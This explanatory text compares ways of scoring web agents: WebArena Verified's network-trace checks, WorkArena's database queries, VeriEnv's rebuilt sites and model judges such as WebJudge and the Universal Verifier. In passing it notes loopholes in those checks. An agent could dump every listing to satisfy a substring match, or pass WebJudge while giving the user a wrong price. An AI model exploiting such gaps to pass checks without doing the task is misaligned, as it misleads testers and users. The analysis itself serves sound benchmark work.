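*WebArena Verified*, ServiceNow's 2025 revision of WebArena, keeps the copied websites but scores attempts differently. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired checks that didn't match their tasks.

The evaluator receives a network trace of each attempt and the agent's answer in a fixed format. The trace is a HAR file, a standard log that web developers use for debugging. It records each request's address and method, and the status code the server returned. The method is usually GET when the browser loads a page and POST when it submits a form. A status code of 200 means the request succeeded, and 404 means the server found no such page.

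ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains the method with the task "Open my todos page", which the reader carries out in place of an agent:

1. The reader clicks "To-Do List" in GitLab's sidebar.
2. The browser sends a GET request for `/dashboard/todos`, GitLab returns the page, and the recording software adds both to the trace.
3. The reader closes the browser and fills in the answer. The type of task is `NAVIGATE`, the status is `SUCCESS`, and there is no data to return.
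4. One evaluator compares this answer with the expected one, and another looks for the request in the trace. The attempt passes only if both checks succeed.

In the documentation's format, the check of the trace looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "evaluator": "NetworkEventEvaluator",
  "last_event_only": true,
  "expected": {
    "url": "__GITLAB__/dashboard/todos",
    "response_status": 200
  }
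}
```

When `last_event_only` is true, only the last page load counts. When it is false, any matching request is enough, so an agent that opened the right list of merge requests and then left it could still pass.

WebArena also scores navigation tasks without a locator, by checking the browser's final address. WebArena Verified differs more from WebArena on tasks that change something on a site. To check a new forum post, WebArena opens the post and reads its text, while WebArena Verified looks for the POST request that submitted the form and can compare the request's values with the expected ones. If an agent types a new price but never presses "Save", the browser doesn't submit the form, so the trace contains no such request.

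The best argument for this method is that a trace is saved as a file, so a tester who finds a faulty check can correct it and rescore every old attempt without running the website. With page checks, the tester would have to run the agents again, because resetting the site erased what they had done. The method also needs no selectors, which break when a developer changes the page.

The agents still need working websites. *Web$hell* (October 2026) reported results for only 789 of the 812 tasks because its researchers couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require.

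### Answers with a fixed format

ServiceNow gives an example of a task that asks for monthly order counts, in which the agent writes the first three months as "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The evaluator converts the month names to a standard spelling and the counts to numbers, then checks whether the agent's list exactly matches the expected one.

The agent must also report which type of task it has done: `RETRIEVE`, `MUTATE` (change something) or `NAVIGATE`. An agent asked to find a piece of data might only open the page that contains it and report `NAVIGATE`. WebArena could pass this attempt because the browser is at the right address, but WebArena Verified fails it because the reported type is wrong. An agent that returns the right data but reports the wrong type also fails.

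For impossible tasks, status codes replace "N/A". For example, `NOT_FOUND_ERROR` means that something doesn't exist, and `PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR` means that the user isn't allowed to do something. An agent that gives up on every task with the same code can pass only the tasks for which that code is right.

*WebArena Verified* reports that all these changes together reduced false negatives by about 11% for the developers' baseline agent. If the reduction is relative, 100 missed successes would become 89, which is a modest improvement. A reduction of 11 percentage points would be more substantial. The figure comes from one agent, and agents differ in how often they write answers that the old checks rejected.

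Exact comparison works only if the question has an exact answer, so ServiceNow had to rewrite vague tasks. For example, a request for a product's main criticisms became a search for low-rated reviews. Few of the revised tasks may now require an agent to interpret text. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, the agent Baya writes a complete program for each task before it receives any content from the website. The program can call a language model to interpret text, but only 11 of 627 programs (1.8%) did so when they ran. An earlier analysis of the original WebArena estimated that 19% of tasks might need such a call. The rewritten tasks probably explain only part of the difference, because Baya is also instructed to use ordinary code wherever possible.

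### Two descriptions of the same benchmark

According to ServiceNow's documentation, each task in *WebArena Verified* has one check of the agent's answer and any number of checks of the network trace. The public version therefore infers the stored data from what the browser sent and how the server responded, although the paper's abstract mentions checks of "backend state" for tasks that change something, which suggests that the evaluator looks up the data itself.

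Inferring the outcome from the agent's requests is usually sound, because a server that accepts a form normally saves its contents. It fails if the agent publishes the right post and then deletes it. The request that published the post is still in the trace, so a check that accepts any matching request passes the attempt.

The two descriptions also give different sizes for WebArena Verified Hard, a subset of difficult tasks. The abstract gives 137 tasks and an 83% reduction in evaluation cost, while the documentation gives 258 tasks. The 137 isn't a misprint, since it is 17% of the full 812 tasks, which matches the 83% reduction. The subset probably grew in a later release, so scores on it are comparable only if testers state which version they used.

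### An agent that never sends the expected request

A browser request is a step on the way to a result, and most routes to that result include it, much as they share the key nodes in WebCanvas. For example, an agent can fill in the five-field form in any of the 120 orders and the request will be the same, because the browser sends all five values together at the end. But an agent that doesn't use the form never sends that request.

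Baya is such an agent, because it can publish a forum post through the site's API. The check in WebArena Verified may look for the form's POST request and a 302 response, which redirects the browser to another page. Baya's API request can have a different address, method and content, so the check would mark a correct attempt as failed.

The browser and API routes to the same purchase can differ by much more than one request. To repeat an old order in the shop, a person opens the order history and clicks "Reorder". Through the API, an agent has to look up the customer, identify the product, create a cart, add the product, supply the addresses and submit the order.

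To compare Baya with agents that use the browser, its developers therefore built a common set of checks:

- For written answers and changes to a site, they kept WebArena's original checks but used the revised intents, and corrected the reference data where necessary.
- For navigation tasks, they opened the target page by hand, found content that appears only there and required the agent to return it.
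- Agents that used the browser could also pass by satisfying WebArena Verified's own check of the trace.

Averaged over three language models, Baya completed 77.8% of the 581 tasks in the comparison. An agent that could use both the browser and the API completed 66.7%, and one limited to the browser completed 55.1%. The last rule gave Baya's competitors another way to pass, so it can't explain Baya's lead.

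The developers also excluded 42 of the 623 single-site tasks they considered. They judged these tasks ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably, even though WebArena Verified's developers had already audited them. Some required the agent to draft a message without submitting it, which leaves nothing in the site's records to check.

Network checks can also depend on the agent's route more than they need to. Browsers usually send the server the address of the page the user came from, in a part of the request called the referer. In one of ServiceNow's examples, the task is to open a product's page, and the check requires the agent to have come from the search results. An agent that finds the same product through a menu fails, as it would under action matching. The referer condition is optional, so an annotator can avoid this by leaving it out.

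The trace also doesn't show how a page looks. For the green polo shirt task, a check could confirm which product the agent added to the wish list, but the annotator would have to list every acceptable shirt in advance. ServiceNow says its method can't verify colours, text on the page or content that loads later.

### Querying the site's records

An evaluator that can query the stored data can check the outcome whether the agent used a form or an API. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) tests agents this way on ServiceNow's business software. The benchmark has 33 tasks, varied to produce 19,912 versions.

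In five of the tasks, the agent creates a record, such as a new user, by filling in a form with 1 to 26 fields. The evaluator queries the database for the entries the agent created and compares each value with the expected one. In nine others, the agent orders equipment from a catalogue, and the evaluator checks the items, quantities and specifications, so an order for three laptops would fail if the task was to order one.

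It makes sense to query this software's records instead of its pages. The pages contain frames within frames and non-standard HTML, and the text of a single page can be 40,000 to 500,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). A locator for such a page would be hard to write and would break easily, whereas the record behind the page is a short list of fields and values.

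Some tasks, however, can't be scored from records. Sorting or filtering a list may change only what the browser displays, so the evaluator checks the 12 list tasks in the browser. For the other seven tasks, it checks the agent's answer, the page the agent reached or which user is logged in.

Drouin and colleagues also wrote, for each task, a program that completes it. If the program can no longer finish the task after a software update, the developers know the task needs repair. Running these programs automates one of the two tests recommended earlier for any check, confirming that it returns 1 after a correct attempt.

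The evaluator needs permission to read the data. In *WorkArena++* (2024), agents work on "Personal Developer Instances", copies of the software that ServiceNow hosts for developers, and the benchmark's code uses their APIs. The tester doesn't have to run the server but does depend on ServiceNow for access. No commercial shop gives outside testers similar access to its orders. Where access exists, the method can be very accurate on simple tasks. In AgentRewardBench, 34 of the 37 real successes passed WorkArena's checks.

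### Rebuilding websites to get at their data

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, avoid the problem of access by having an AI system rebuild the websites. Their method, VeriEnv, has three stages:

1. A coding agent based on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real website. It writes a working imitation with its own database, tries it out in a browser and repairs the faults it finds.
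2. The coding agent also writes a small Python library for querying the database, which the web agents can't use.
3. A language model invents tasks for the site. For each one, it writes a program that uses the library to work out the correct result.

One task asks for the name and lowest monthly price of the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program runs the search itself:

```python
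client.search_listings(q='Columbus, OH', sort='price_asc', limit=1)
```

The result is Reed-Hill Apartments, so the check becomes `must_include("Reed-Hill Apartments")`. The reference answer comes from the database, but the comparison is still a substring search, so an agent that copied out every listing in Columbus would pass.

Chae and colleagues built 149 websites with 7,400 tasks. Each site and its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, or about seven cents per task. By comparison, Miyai and colleagues spent more than 300 hours annotating 532 tasks by hand.

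The checks are inexpensive but often wrong. Four graduate students reviewed a sample of about 30 tasks and found that 90% could be carried out, but that the checks gave the right verdict only 76% of the time. With so small a sample, the checks' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The most common cause of wrong verdicts was a faulty reset, which filled the database with different random data and left the recorded answer out of date. Running the program again after each reset corrects this. Chae and colleagues call their checks a "conservative but reliable foundation" because they always return the same verdict for the same state, but this also means that a check with an outdated answer repeats the same wrong verdict every time.

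The rewards were still useful for training. Chae and colleagues trained small models to imitate attempts that had passed the checks, then tested them on WebArena-Lite, whose websites weren't used in training. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 7.9% to 13.9%, and a small Llama model's rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Success on a copy of a site doesn't guarantee success on the real one. The copies lack some of the real sites' features, and the library for checking results leaves out payments and logins. An analysis of the coding agent's errors covered 136 sites, and the agent failed to produce a usable copy of 39 of them, often because the software to start the server was missing.

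### Judging attempts on live websites

On a live website, the tester can record the browser's requests but can't query the company's data or reset the site. The requests can also change without notice. Many benchmarks for live sites therefore use a model judge. The best known, WebVoyager, has 643 tasks on 15 websites, and its judge receives screenshots and the agent's final answer.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) question the high scores on WebVoyager, where some developers had reported success rates near 90%. They built a simple agent that searches Google and opens one of the results, and it completed 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. They also found that the judge often accepted false statements in the agents' final answers.

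Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and the same simple agent completed only 22% of a sample. Its judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists the requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots above a threshold go on to the next step.
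3. It receives the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

Selecting screenshots matters because a long attempt can produce more than 100 of them. A judge that receives them all can overlook the important one, and a judge that receives only the last can miss a filter the agent set earlier. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer so that false claims can't mislead it. As a result, an agent could open the right page, tell the user the wrong price and still pass.

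At least two people labelled each attempt by six agents. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. The success rates WebJudge gave the agents differed from the human ones by 3.8 percentage points on average. The largest difference was for Claude Computer Use 3.7, which completed 56.3% of the tasks by the human labels and 47.3% by WebJudge's.

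Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on the attempts in AgentRewardBench, where no earlier judge had a precision above 70%. With o4-mini, WebJudge reached 82.0% precision, close to the 83.8% of the benchmarks' own checks. It was also stricter than the experts, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 33.3% on WebArena, compared with their 55.1%.

Tasks on live websites need constant upkeep. Xue and colleagues found that 47% of the 650 Mind2Web tasks they reviewed no longer worked or had outdated reference trajectories. In 2026, Chae and colleagues could use only 220 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks because some of the websites blocked their agents.

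### Operator's 87% and 68.6%

OpenAI reported that Operator, its 2025 web agent, completed 87% of WebVoyager's tasks. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) measured a 68.6% success rate for Operator on a revised version of the benchmark. In their study, people judged all the attempts using written criteria for each task and agreed with each other 95.9% of the time.

The revision has 535 tasks. Each one names the website the agent must use, since the original let agents go elsewhere if they got stuck. A script sets all dates relative to the day of the test, because more than 75 of the original tasks had fixed dates that had passed. Akkil and colleagues also replaced questions that a model could answer from memory, such as the men's 100-metre world record.

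The difference of 18.4 percentage points doesn't measure the error of a model judge, because the new tasks are harder and OpenAI didn't disclose how it judged the attempts or which tasks it removed. The lower figure is still better evidence of what Operator could do, because the tasks and criteria are public. It is also fairly close to the 61.3% success rate that human evaluators found for Operator on Online-Mind2Web.

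The audit shows how much testers' decisions can affect a published score. The developers of the agent Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, although many were just difficult. They also had people review only the attempts that their judge had marked as failed or uncertain, which could raise the score but not lower it. Skyvern's developers changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

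### How often judges agree with people

The percentage of verdicts on which a judge and a person agree can be misleading, as with the ClawBench judge that would have done better by failing every attempt. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them gives the verdict "success". Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a judge that marks everything as a failure gets 0.

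*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares judges on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 human-labelled attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 of the attempts. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106, which are attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks.

Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also checks for side effects, such as a warranty the user didn't request, which criteria written in advance would miss. The verifier gives one score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether it achieved the goal. An agent that did everything right until a login page blocked it gets a high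 score but still fails the task.

These are the results for the verdict on the goal:

| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 attempts | Failures passed | Successes missed | Kappa, 106 attempts | Failures passed | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
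| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

Running the older judges on a newer model made them stricter, but it also made them miss more successes. The Universal Verifier did better with the same model, so its advantage comes mainly from its design. It still missed almost a third of the real successes.

The rates for the 106 attempts imply that about 17 succeeded. WebJudge with o4-mini passed roughly 51, including 36 failures, which would have given a success rate of 48% instead of 16%. It agreed with people 64% of the time, compared with the 85.7% Xue and colleagues measured with the same model. Fara-7B fails more often than the agents in that study, which gives a lenient judge more chances to be wrong. Rosset and colleagues also count an attempt as failed if it had an unwanted side effect or the agent made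 a false claim. A judge's accuracy on one set of agents therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, since the annotators' agreement with one another was only moderate, with a kappa between 0.53 and 0.57. The annotators judged each of the 106 attempts before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning. Their agreement with the verifier rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63, and nearly all the judgments they changed went from success to failure. The verifier may have pointed out mistakes that people had overlooked, but some annotators may have deferred to it.

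The choice of judge can change a benchmark score considerably. On the same WebVoyager attempts by an agent based on GPT-5, the benchmark's own judge gave a success rate of 90.6% and the Universal Verifier gave 71.0%. The true rate may lie between them, because the first judge tends to count failures as successes and the second tends to count successes as failures.

Even expert labels depend on what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues, applying stricter rules of their own, judged eight of 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful to be failures. If the stricter rules are right, the checks on those benchmarks missed fewer real successes than the experts' labels imply.

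In a newer approach, *VeriCUA* (2026), the judge looks for missing evidence itself by operating the software or running code, and combines what it finds. This makes it more like an evaluator that queries records, which also needs access to the software after the attempt.

### The four sources compared

| Evidence | What it needs | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page locators | A website that the tester can reset and open after the attempt, and a selector for each check | Text and images that the site displays from its stored data | Anything the annotator didn't select, and changes that the agent later undid |
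| Network traces | A recording of the browser's requests, and knowledge of which requests a correct attempt sends | Pages opened and forms submitted, including changes that the agent later undid | The look of the page, and anything done outside the recorded browser |
| The site's records | Permission to query the data, and knowledge of how the site stores it | Exact stored values, however the agent changed them | What only the browser displays, such as a sorted list, and rules broken along the way |
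| Model judges | Screenshots, a capable model, and human labels to measure its errors | Anything visible during the attempt, including side effects nobody predicted | Stored data that never appeared on screen, and details that the model overlooks |
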